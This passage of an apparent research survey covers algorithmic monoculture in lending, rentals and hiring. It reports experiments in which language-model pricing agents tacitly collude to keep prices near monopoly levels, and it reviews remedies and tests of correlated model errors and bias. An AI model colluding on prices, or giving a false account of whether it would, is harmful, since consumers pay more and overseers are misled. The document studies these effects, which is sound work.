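Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on scarcity. Once one landlord has let a flat to Ann, she is no longer available to the other. A lender that approves everyone above a cut-off does not have to choose between Ann and Ben, and its approval does not stop another lender from approving them too. The result about lower quality therefore does not apply to such loans. A more accurate score improves each lender's decisions whoever else uses it, and the remaining harm is to people below the cut-off.

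Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that scarcity removes much of this harm as well. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper with Jon Kleinberg.) If 100 people compete for 90 jobs and employers fill them all, 10 people are left without work whether or not the employers share a model, though sharing one may change who those 10 are. In their view, people who expect a shared model to leave more people without work imagine that each firm hires everyone above a fixed score, and so assume without noticing that there are more jobs when firms use different models.

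This is a strong objection for rented flats, at least in the short run, when the number of flats is fixed. It is weaker if landlords would rather leave a flat empty than accept an applicant below the cut-off. It also leaves out the fees and weeks of searching that a household spends on applications that cannot succeed.

Hedden and Raghavan extend the argument to lending because, they argue, creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This is less convincing for US mortgages. A lender that sells a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac gets its money back and can lend it again, so applicants mainly have to meet a standard and seldom compete with one another. Home insurance is probably similar until an insurer reaches the limit of what it will cover in one area. In these markets, a shared model can change how many people are refused by every firm, as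 well as who they are. In the example at the start of the section, 99,968 people got at least one offer when the five lenders' decisions were independent, and 80,000 did when the lenders used the same model.

### What independent tests cost lenders

Some of those additional loans would be bad. *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition* (Broecker, 1990) models banks that test applicants imperfectly and independently, and then compete on interest rates. As the number of banks grows, more applicants pass at least one test, and the average creditworthiness of the people who can get a loan falls.

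Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants would repay a loan, and that a lender's test passes 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. A single lender approves 64 people who would repay and 4 who would not, so 5.9% of its borrowers default. If there are five lenders with independent tests and applicants can try all five, almost all of the 80 get a loan, but so do about 13 of the 20 who would not repay, and the share of borrowers who default rises to 14.4%.

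Competition makes this worse for lenders that charge more than their rivals. If there are only two lenders, and they charge the same interest rate and split the borrowers evenly, about 8.6% of each lender's borrowers default. If one lender cuts its rate slightly, everyone who passes its test borrows from it, and its default rate falls to 5.9%. The other lender is left with people who passed its test but failed its rival's, and 20% of them default. Broecker shows that when all banks charge the same rate, a bank always has this reason to undercut the others.

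The lender that charges more faces what economists call a winner's curse, because winning a customer is a sign that others have turned that customer down. *Interbank Competition with Costly Screening* notes that the banks in Broecker's model, where tests cost nothing, have no stable set of fixed rates. It finds that a stable common rate does exist if each additional unit of screening costs more than the last. Gorton and He (2005), in *Bank Credit Cycles*, argue that competition over how much to spend on private information about borrowers can produce periodic credit crunches.

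A shared test would remove the winner's curse. Anyone who fails it at one lender fails it at all of them, so no lender ends up lending to people the others rejected. This is an inference from Broecker's model, in which all tests are independent, but it suggests that shared models could let lenders charge less, since they would have fewer defaults to cover. They might not do so, because lenders that all quote from the same estimate may also compete less on price.

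There may be a way to get most of the benefits of both. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared model can combine all the information that separate models would use, a technique called ensembling. In the example, let all five lenders run all five tests and approve anyone who passes at least three:

| System | Creditworthy applicants refused by all five lenders | Borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|
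| One shared test | 20% | 5.9% |
| Five independent tests | 0.03% | 14.4% |
| One shared majority vote of five tests | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The majority vote is better than the single shared test on both counts. Hedden and Raghavan found a similar ordering in simulations of hiring with 1,000 candidates, where a shared average of many estimates selected the best people, separate estimates came close behind, and a single shared estimate was worst. But they acknowledge that ensembling may be impractical, because the extra data and modelling cost money and each further source may add little. The example also overstates how well both systems that use five tests perform, because it assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Real models often learn from overlapping data, so a majority vote would correct fewer errors, and separate lenders would accept fewer of the applicants whom other lenders reject.

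### Two fair lenders and an unfair market

So far, the people harmed by a shared model could belong to any group. *Fairness under Competition* (Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz, 2025) shows how the harm can fall on one group even when every lender passes a standard fairness test called equal opportunity, which requires a lender to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group.

Suppose two lenders each approve 60% of creditworthy applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Both have plenty of data on group A, and each has built its own model for that group. Neither has enough data on group B, so both buy the same model from a vendor. If the lenders' decisions on group A are independent, its creditworthy applicants have a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) of being refused by both, so 84% get at least one offer. In group B, both lenders refuse the same 40% of creditworthy applicants,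 so only 60% get an offer.

Neither lender's own records would reveal this gap of 24 percentage points. It depends on how closely the two lenders' decisions match in each group:

gap = √(β1(1 − β1)) × √(β2(1 − β2)) × |ρA − ρB|

In this formula, β1 and β2 are the shares of creditworthy applicants whom each lender wrongly refuses, and ρA and ρB are the correlations between the two lenders' decisions in each group. With β at 0.4 for both lenders, the square roots multiply to 0.24. If the correlation in group B were 0.5 instead of 1, the gap would be 12 points. In the worst case for these error rates, the lenders never refuse the same creditworthy member of group A, so every creditworthy applicant in that group gets an offer and the gap is 40 points.

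Greater accuracy narrows the gap between independent and identical decisions. If two lenders each wrongly refused only 10% of creditworthy applicants, the gap would be 9 percentage points. Adding lenders widens it. With five lenders that each wrongly refuse 40%, about 99% of creditworthy applicants in group A would get an offer, compared with 60% in group B.

The same gap can arise when lenders share no software. Suppose both lenders serve all of group A, but each serves a different half of group B, perhaps because they have branches in different districts. Each person in group B can then apply to only one lender, and 60% of the group's creditworthy members get an offer. Gradwohl and colleagues treat this as a separate cause of unfairness. Because of it, a market-wide gap between groups is not by itself evidence that the lenders use the same vendor.

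Correcting each lender separately can even create a gap between groups across the market. Suppose the two lenders again decide independently on group A, each approving 60% of the creditworthy, but use the shared model for group B, approving 84%. Each lender looks biased against group A, yet 84% of creditworthy people in both groups get an offer from at least one lender. If a regulator makes the lenders lower group B's rate to 60%, only 60% of group B get an offer, compared with 84% of group A. If the lenders instead raise group A's rate to 84%, then 97% of group A get an offer, compared with 84% of group B. In experiments with data from Lending Club, an online lender, Gradwohl and colleagues found that such corrections often made the market less fair.

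The main example assumes that a lender can see which group an applicant belongs to and choose the model based on it. A US lender cannot lawfully do this by race. But a lender might use its own model for people with long credit histories and a vendor's for people with short ones, and if short histories are more common in one group, part of the gap would reappear. The calculation also counts any offer as a success, whatever the interest rate. Borrowers with several offers can bargain, so the true disadvantage of a group screened by every lender with the same model could be larger or smaller than 24 points.

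### Whether it is wrong for every firm to refuse the same person

Gradwohl and colleagues' example ends in an inequality between groups, which most people would already call unfair. A different question is whether someone who belongs to no disadvantaged group has a complaint when every lender refuses them. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman have argued that they do, even if the model is accurate overall, and Jain and colleagues build on their argument. (Creel is also an author of that paper and of the one by Bommasani and colleagues.)

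The argument holds that the wrong comes from the scale of the exclusion, so making a model less arbitrary does not necessarily cure it. Suppose one lender refuses an applicant because of a quirk in its model, such as a bad repayment record among the few people in its data who went to the same college. This is foolish, but the lender does not owe anyone an efficient way of choosing its customers, and the applicant can try elsewhere. If every lender's model has the same quirk, however, the applicant cannot get a loan anywhere, and being shut out of something so important calls for a justification. The quirk does not provide one. A real link with default is a better justification, but it may still not be enough, because it shows only that the refusals are good for lenders.

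Bommasani and colleagues argue for a similar conclusion using Elizabeth Anderson's view that people in a just society must be able to relate to each other as equals. Those who cannot get credit, work or education anywhere risk being seen as a lower class. They also draw on Joseph Raz's idea that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Losing the last option damages autonomy far more than losing one of many. They therefore count only people refused by every firm, although they accept that refusal by most firms may also be harmful.

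Jain and colleagues use Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks to decide which cases deserve attention first. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is a strict barrier rather than a mild preference. It is legitimate if there is a good justification for it. Jain and colleagues argue that severity can be reason enough to intervene even when a bottleneck is legitimate. For example, a tenant score that every landlord in a city treats as final would still be a problem even if it were accurate.

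Algorithmic pluralism, the remedy Jain and colleagues propose, does not necessarily require many models. They imagine a rich society that allocates everything with one algorithm, but gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. They count this as pluralism because everyone has repeated chances. Ten landlords using ten vendors would not qualify if they all turned away the same families. Pluralism depends on whether different kinds of people can actually get a home, so variety among vendors or criteria is useful only if it helps them get one. A single model could also help by including some randomness, for example by choosing at random between several equally accurate versions for each decision.

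Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument from exclusion. Besides their point about fixed numbers of places, they dispute that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole racial or social group. One biased model is more likely than 90 models with the same bias, but separate models can also shut out a group, even if none ranks it last, because each firm may prefer someone else. Whether a shared model is riskier than separate ones depends on how biased the available models are. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when it comes from one model than when it emerges from dozens.

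They also question whether separate models give people fairer chances. In one of the studies they discuss, people who send out more applications do better when firms use different models but gain nothing when firms share one. People who can afford more applications tend to be richer, and their advantage would be considerable where landlords charge application fees. To the concern that a shared model could exclude the same people year after year, they reply that any decent model takes account of changes in a person's record. When someone's score improves under a shared model, it improves at every firm at once, whereas firms with separate models may all rank the person higher than before and still refuse them.

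These replies are strongest where the number of places is fixed. Where firms use a cut-off, as many lenders do, Hedden and Raghavan themselves agree that more people would be accepted under separate models, provided that the shared model does not give systematically higher scores. For credit and insurance, the disagreement is therefore largely a factual one about how much the supply of loans and policies responds to the number of people who pass.

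Perhaps the most compelling objection, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is about learning. They study people who repeatedly choose between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, everyone may abandon it and never learn that it was better. They prove that, over a long enough period, this failure is more likely when everyone shares one record than when several groups keep separate ones.

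Lenders face the same difficulty, because they see whether people repay only after lending to them. If a shared score underrates people with irregular incomes and every lender follows it, no lender gathers the evidence that would correct it. Hedden and Raghavan answer that employers with a fixed number of jobs must work down their list of applicants and so try out people they are unsure of, and they expect lenders to do the same. But a lender with a cut-off never has to lend to anyone below it. To gather the missing evidence, it would have to deliberately approve some applicants below the cut-off and bear the losses from those who default. Its competitors could then use what it learned if the results reached the credit records they all share.

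## Experiments with pricing algorithms and language-model sellers

Theory shows that separate pricing programs could keep prices high, but not whether the programs firms might use would do so. Researchers have tested this in artificial markets, where they set the demand and so know the competitive price exactly.

### The standard laboratory market

Most of the recent experiments use a market from a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano and three other economists. Each seller offers one product, which costs $1 to supply. In every period all sellers choose a price at the same time, and afterwards they see each other's prices and their own sales. They cannot send messages. A seller that charges p attracts this share of potential customers:

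share = exp((2 − p) / 0.25) / (1 + the sum of the same exp term for every seller)

The 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives a competitive price of about $1.47 with two sellers and a monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, of about $1.93. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price reduces each seller's share of potential customers from 47% to 36.5% and raises the share who buy nothing from 6% to 27%.

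A profit index puts the results on a common scale:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Each seller earns about $0.22 per potential customer at the competitive price and $0.34 at the monopoly price, so an average profit of $0.28 gives an index of 0.5. A low index does not always mean low prices, because the index also falls when prices rise so far above the monopoly level that customers leave (Lee 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects*).

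### Sellers that learn by trial and error

The sellers in the 2020 study used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with a row for each combination of prices the sellers could have charged last period and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from that choice. The program usually picks the price with the highest entry in the current row, but it sometimes picks one at random, less and less often as time goes on. After each period it corrects the entry it used. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use this rule:

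new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best entry in the next row)

The last term lets the program learn to avoid price cuts. A cut may earn a good profit today but lead to a row where both sellers charge low prices. The low entries in that row then reduce the estimate for the cut.

Calvano and his colleagues found that two such programs reached prices well above the competitive level. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rewrote their software in another programming language and confirmed the result, with a profit index of 0.7 to 0.9. After prices had settled, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, a price war followed, and both then returned to high prices. Nothing would explain this pattern if the programs had merely failed to learn that undercutting pays.

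It is less clear whether a firm could use such a program. Keppo and colleagues, following the 2020 study, ended training only when the preferred price in every row had stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which is 274 years for a landlord who changes rents once a day. A firm could train the program in a simulation instead, but the simulation would have to resemble its real market and rivals. The table also grows quickly with the number of sellers. With 20 possible prices, it has 400 rows for two sellers and 3.2 million for five.

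Prices also depend on which learning program the sellers use. Bichler and colleagues paired seven other programs with each other and with copies of themselves for 10 million periods, in a more competitive market where all customers buy from the cheapest seller. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. Two copies of one program kept prices close to the most customers would pay, so learning by trial and error can lead to high prices but doesn't necessarily make them likely.

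### Language models and the wording of their instructions

A language model needs no training in the market it enters, so the main practical objection to Q-learning does not apply to it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 into the standard market for 300 periods. In each period they gave each copy the cost of the product, up to 100 periods of past prices and results, and its own notes from the previous period. They told it to maximise long-run profit but did not give it the demand formula, suggest coordination or mention that its rival was a program.

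The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first version included a line that the model should not "take actions which undermine profitability", and the second included a line that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but they were much higher with the first, where profits were close to the monopoly level. Models given the first version also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second version did not give the models knowledge they lacked.

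To find out what kept prices up, Fish and colleagues restarted finished runs from an early period and changed only the model's notes. In 3,024 restarts they replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the next price rose by $0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by almost as much. The notes therefore affect prices. But $0.039 is only about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and just 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original notes mention a price war.

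The models also followed each other's prices. With the first version of the instructions, a $1 price cut by a rival was associated with a cut of about 10 cents in the next period, compared with 2 cents with the second version. Fish and colleagues interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment. It is weaker evidence of such a pattern than the forced price cut in the Q-learning study, because ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does.

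The main results held when Fish and colleagues used the much newer GPT-5.2. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same two versions of the instructions, and the results held only partly. Prices were again higher with the first version, and 76% of runs ended above the competitive price. With the second, only 29% did, and the average price was below the competitive level. The effect of the wording looks fairly robust, but whether a given wording leads to prices above the competitive level depends on the model.

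A firm cannot rely on a language model's own answer about whether using it would lead to collusion. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no.

### Differences in patience, data and software

In these experiments both sellers use the same model with the same information. Real firms have different goals, data and software, and theory suggests that this should make high prices harder to maintain. Keppo and colleagues tested the idea with a small open version of DeepSeek's R1 model and repeated part of the work with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They made a seller patient by telling it to value next period's profit at 95% of this period's, or short-sighted by telling it to ignore the future. These are the average prices relative to the competitive price:

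| Two sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| Both short-sighted | about 0% | −29% |

Differences between sellers in patience and data lowered prices with both models. But even with these differences, the GPT-5-mini sellers charged more than the monopoly price, which in this market is only 31% above the competitive price. High prices can fairly be called "fragile" among the DeepSeek sellers, but not among the GPT-5-mini sellers.

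Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek seller with a Q-learning program. Prices never settled, and they ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. A difference in model size had almost no effect on how much prices rose. When a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) faced one with 14 billion, prices still rose by 21%, but they took more than twice as long to settle.

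Keppo and colleagues see the result on data as support for the government's case against RealPage, which concerns landlords' private information. But the less informed seller in their experiment could not see its rival's past prices at all, whereas landlords can read each other's advertised rents. The experiment had no condition that withheld private records but left public prices visible, so it did not test the effect of private information alone.

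Bichler and colleagues examined the same question with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, measuring prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). When two sellers saw a full list of past prices and set a new price every period, prices ended near 1. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the list with a summary, roughly halved the price level on this scale. Prices fell to 0.13 when the researchers made both changes, had the model decide only every 50 periods, and asked it for probabilities over a range of prices instead of a single price. Asking for probabilities had no effect by itself. Each result is an average of five runs that varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

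Hiding prices from just one seller can work less well. Bichler and colleagues tried this in their market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, the cost is 0.10 and customers will pay at most 0.36. The fully informed seller kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could profit by charging slightly less. The average price was 0.26, lower than the 0.36 when both could see everything but still far above cost. Near the end, the seller with less information took 71% of the profit. This was a single run, but it shows that a firm can benefit from a rival's high prices without seeing them.

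### Mixing models from different companies

Would rents be more competitive if landlords bought pricing agents from competing AI companies? Lee tested four sellers at a time, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

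| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across all single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The outcome depended on which models were present. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market greatly increased the sellers' profits, while prices were close to competitive in the market with one seller of each kind. That last result is the strongest of the comparisons between mixed and single-model markets. The others are suggestive, because none remains statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons.

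The price paths suggest that prices stayed high largely because the programs stopped adjusting them. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods before mostly levelling off. After that, when a rival undercut a Gemini seller, the seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time. For Claude sellers, the figure was 18%. These responses were too infrequent to be the punishment that, in theory, keeps prices high.

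A seller can exploit such a market by undercutting the others. If four sellers charge $2.05 and one cuts its price to $1.50, that seller's profit rises from $0.20 to $0.34 per potential customer. The DeepSeek sellers did this to a small extent. In the markets they shared with Gemini, which kept prices up, they charged $1.79 on average against Gemini's $1.85 and had a profit index of 0.87 against Gemini's 0.59. Lee expects the ranking of the models to change as companies replace them, and more capable models may exploit opportunities that these did not.

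### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They measured every price against the competitive price for two sellers and reported rises of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers join the market. Working out the benchmarks from the demand formula for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

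| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Rise above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.93 | $1.80 | 22% |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | 15% |

Three sellers reached the full monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that coordination failed. But even the lowest-priced of the five was charging 15% more than the competitive price at the end. Adding sellers beyond three seems to help customers, though less than the published percentages suggest. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, four Gemini sellers held the highest possible price from period 74 to the end.

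### When people choose whether to use the program

All these experiments assume that firms adopt a pricing program and leave it alone. Normann and colleagues ran an experiment in which some people could choose whether to use a program, and prices ended lower when they had that choice. A third of the 300 participants set prices without a program. Another third could let the program set all their prices for a whole game, and the rest could take its price as a recommendation and change it whenever they liked. Each person played five games against other participants, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

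Between 45% and 86% of participants used the program, depending on the game and the version. More participants used it when they could override it. In the first game, prices were highest among participants who could hand over control completely. But use of the program declined with experience, and final prices were lower in both groups that could use it.

The result for full delegation is the more surprising of the two, because players could not override the program during a game. They could still decline to use it in the next game and undercut someone who did. A landlord who lets software change rents automatically is in a similar position, but changing vendors is slower and more expensive than making a different choice at the start of a game. The experiment is good evidence that a program that colludes with copies of itself does not necessarily raise prices in a market of human sellers,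 but weaker evidence about firms that have already built their business around such a program.

Firms may also adopt a program for reasons unrelated to high prices. In one version of the experiment by Bichler and colleagues, the Gemini seller earned 71% to 72% of all profit against four older learning programs, mainly by undercutting them. A firm could reasonably buy such a product to compete harder. The effect on customers would then depend on what happened once its rivals bought one too.

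### Remedies tested on language-model sellers

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude, but experiments have produced conflicting results. In the experiments of Keppo and colleagues, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered the price charged by two patient GPT-5-mini sellers from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. Garra found that a warning lowered DeepSeek sellers' prices but left some above the competitive level. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban.

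The models, wording and markets all differed, so there is no single explanation for the disagreement. Under the most successful instruction, a seller charging $1.04 earns about a tenth of the profit it would make at the competitive price, and few firms would keep a pricing program that did this. A regulator would have to require the instruction and check that firms used it, which Keppo and colleagues consider impractical at present.

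Remedies that change what sellers earn worked better. Garra reduced the sellers' profits by the damages they could expect to pay for overcharging, an idea based on Harrington's older model of cartels. This brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine does not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge do.

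The earlier example of two landlords shows why. Their best joint rent is 50, compared with a competitive rent of 33.3. If they expect to pay a fixed fine, 50 is still the best rent for as long as they coordinate. If they expect to pay back 30% of everything they charge above 33.3, each earns (100 − p) × (0.7p + 10) at a rent of p, which peaks at a rent of 42.9. This penalty is difficult to apply outside the laboratory because someone must first work out the competitive rent.

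Garra's most effective remedy was adding a seller, which pushed prices below the competitive level calculated for a market that includes the extra seller. In housing, the equivalent would be constructing a new building, which takes years.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced their rules with software. In their markets, two firms choose how much of each product to supply, and they can collude by dividing the products between them. A public rulebook set out the allowed conduct and the penalties, and a separate program monitored the market's results and imposed the penalties. The researchers ran 90 markets under each set of rules, with models from the same company and from different ones. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of markets with no rules and in 5.6% with enforced rules. The improvement is large, but unlike any housing regulator, the enforcement program had access to every result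 in a small market whose rules its designers knew.

### What rental housing adds

Bichler and colleagues acknowledge that real pricing involves limited stock, customers who have to search, and sellers who change prices at different times. Rental housing has all three, and their effects are not all in the same direction.

Limited stock changes the incentives to coordinate, because a landlord can't take more tenants than the building holds, whereas a seller in the standard market can serve everyone who comes. In the example of the two landlords, one who undercuts the joint rent of 50 gains 312.5 a month if flats are unlimited. If each building has only 60 flats, the best cut is to 45, which fills the building and gains 200. The competitive rent also rises, from 33.3 to 40, because neither landlord has room for the tenants that a lower rent would attract. A breakdown of cooperation therefore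 costs each landlord 100 a month instead of 277.8. Limited stock thus reduces the gain from cutting rents, the punishment for doing so, and the gain from coordinating at all.

Leases slow tenants' reaction to rent changes. Customers in the experiments choose again in every period, but a tenant on a one-year lease chooses once a year. A landlord who cuts the rent therefore wins tenants gradually, which gives rivals time to respond before the cut becomes profitable. It is also unclear how much time in a housing market one experimental period represents. If a period is a month, the 300 periods in the experiments by Fish and colleagues amount to 25 years.

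Moving costs let landlords charge more at renewal without coordinating with each other. Someone who would have to pay $3,000 to move may accept a rent increase of $200 a month for the next year, even if the flat next door is cheaper. Moving costs also give landlords a reason to attract new tenants with low rents. None of the experiments includes moving costs, so their competitive price is not the right benchmark for a building full of long-standing tenants.

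The experiments also have at most five sellers. A city has hundreds of buildings, although a renter who needs two bedrooms near a particular school may have only a handful to choose from. None of the experiments has sellers giving private records to a common vendor that recommends prices to all of them, the arrangement at issue in the RealPage case.

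## Tests of whether different models refuse the same people

After one lender refuses someone, applying to another helps only if the second lender's model judges that person differently. Researchers have tested how similar models' decisions are, using small models trained for the purpose, language models and, in one case, the records of a company that screens job applicants.

### Shared data and shared foundation models

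In 2022 Bommasani and colleagues tested their component-sharing hypothesis on several datasets about people. One of these, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan contracts. The researchers trained one model to predict whether a loan was good or bad and another to predict whether the loan amount was above 2,000. They trained both models on the same people's records in one version of the experiment, and trained each model on different people's records from the same dataset in the other.

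H, the ratio of the observed rate of systemic failure to the rate expected if the models failed independently, was generally higher when the models had learned from the same people. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The difference in H shrank as the training sets grew. A national lender has far more than 1,000 records, so sharing exactly the same borrowers may matter less at that scale than it did in the experiment.

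Results were mixed for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that firms adapt to their own tasks. In one test, models predicted from photographs of celebrities whether each person wore earrings or a necklace. Models adapted from one foundation model failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among the adapted models, failures overlapped more when the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model.

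In the credit and photograph experiments, the models predicted different things about each person. Competing lenders all try to predict the same thing, which probably makes their errors more alike than the errors in those experiments.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two good models will often agree because both are right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a test with four options per question, the average across 71 models was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second test, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

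The chance figures are a little too low, because some wrong answers are chosen more often than others. But that doesn't explain why more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the first test, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average gave the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both got wrong. Being from the same company added only about 2 percentage points to the rate of agreement on that test and 7 on the other.

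Models sold under different brands can also be nearly identical. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them. A landlord who switched from one such vendor to the other would not get a second opinion.

### When models gain by being different

In these tests the models had no reason to disagree. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave them one. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name, for example, a city or a colour. Some had only to give a valid answer, others were to match an unseen partner, and the rest were to avoid matching. These are the shares of pairs that gave the same answer:

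| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward for being different, but they still gave matching answers more often than people did. In their written reasoning, they usually decided to pick something obscure, which was the right approach, but copies of a model often picked the same obscure thing. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 answers and choose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%.

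Naming a city is very different from judging a borrower, but the result matters for lenders because they can profit from finding good borrowers whom their rivals overlook. If several copies of a model are told to look for such borrowers, they may pick the same people. Using different models helped much more here than in the tests of shared errors. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Houser and others of a task closer to screening, in which language models agreed with each other about CVs more than human resources professionals did.

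### Job applications

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 jobs, and compared the results with human ratings of a quarter of the pairs. For two typical models from different companies, the gaps between model and human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This overstates how similar the models' errors are, because both gaps include the same human's mistakes. If two models and a person all made independent errors of equal size, the correlation would still be 0.5.

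A simulation based on the ratings had 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' choices were independent, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would have caused, but it still left far more applicants without an interview than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of these exclusions were harmful.

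The results changed when each firm had one job to fill. In markets with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, successful applicants got employers they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model. Firms did worst with a single shared model and best with the newest models from five companies, which were more alike than a random selection of models but also more accurate.

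*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant also makes models more alike. The researchers tested ten open models from different developers, each before and after this post-training. The models repeatedly chose which of two candidates to interview, and a candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other one. Exclusion rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after.

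For comparison, ten models choosing between two candidates independently and at random would exclude about 1.1% by this definition, and ten that always agreed would exclude 50%. Much of the increase seems to come from better judgement, since after post-training the models' choices depended more on how well a candidate's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy.

The researchers made several versions of each candidate that differed only in name and graduation date, so better judgement can't explain the effect of age. After post-training, the models excluded 20.1% of the older versions and 14.5% of the younger ones. Eight of the ten models had shifted against older candidates. An older applicant who faced one model and then applied to an employer with a different one would therefore probably meet the same bias.

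### Loan and tenant files

Tests with loan files show that models can differ in how often they refuse. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models the same 8,373 mortgage applications from 2023, all of which lenders had denied. The models saw income, debts, the size of the loan relative to the property's value and some facts about the neighbourhood. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the applications from mostly Hispanic areas of New York, and a version adapted for finance denied 50.4%.

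Testing whether two models refuse the same people requires comparing their decisions file by file, because denial rates alone don't determine how much the refusals overlap. With these two rates, the share of applicants denied by both models could be anywhere from 5.1% to 50.4%. It would be 27.6% if the models' decisions were independent.

The models did share a bias against applications from minority areas. Agarwal and colleagues presented each application a second time with the figures for a mostly white area of similar relative income. Three of the four models, including the two related Llama models, denied the original version significantly more often in most combinations of state and racial group. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions, it usually gave more reasons for denying the one from the minority area. A borrower who reapplies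 has to address those reasons, so two models with different approval rates can still disadvantage the same people.

*Accept or Deny?* (2025) evaluated ten open models, two of them adapted for finance, on loan approval. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rental application, which models rate from 0 to 100. The applicant earns $60,000 a year and has a credit score of 680, good references and no missed rent in five years. Ratings of such an applicant could show whether models react to personal characteristics, but measuring whether models refuse the same people would require many applications, including weak and borderline ones, and a record of every model's answer to each.

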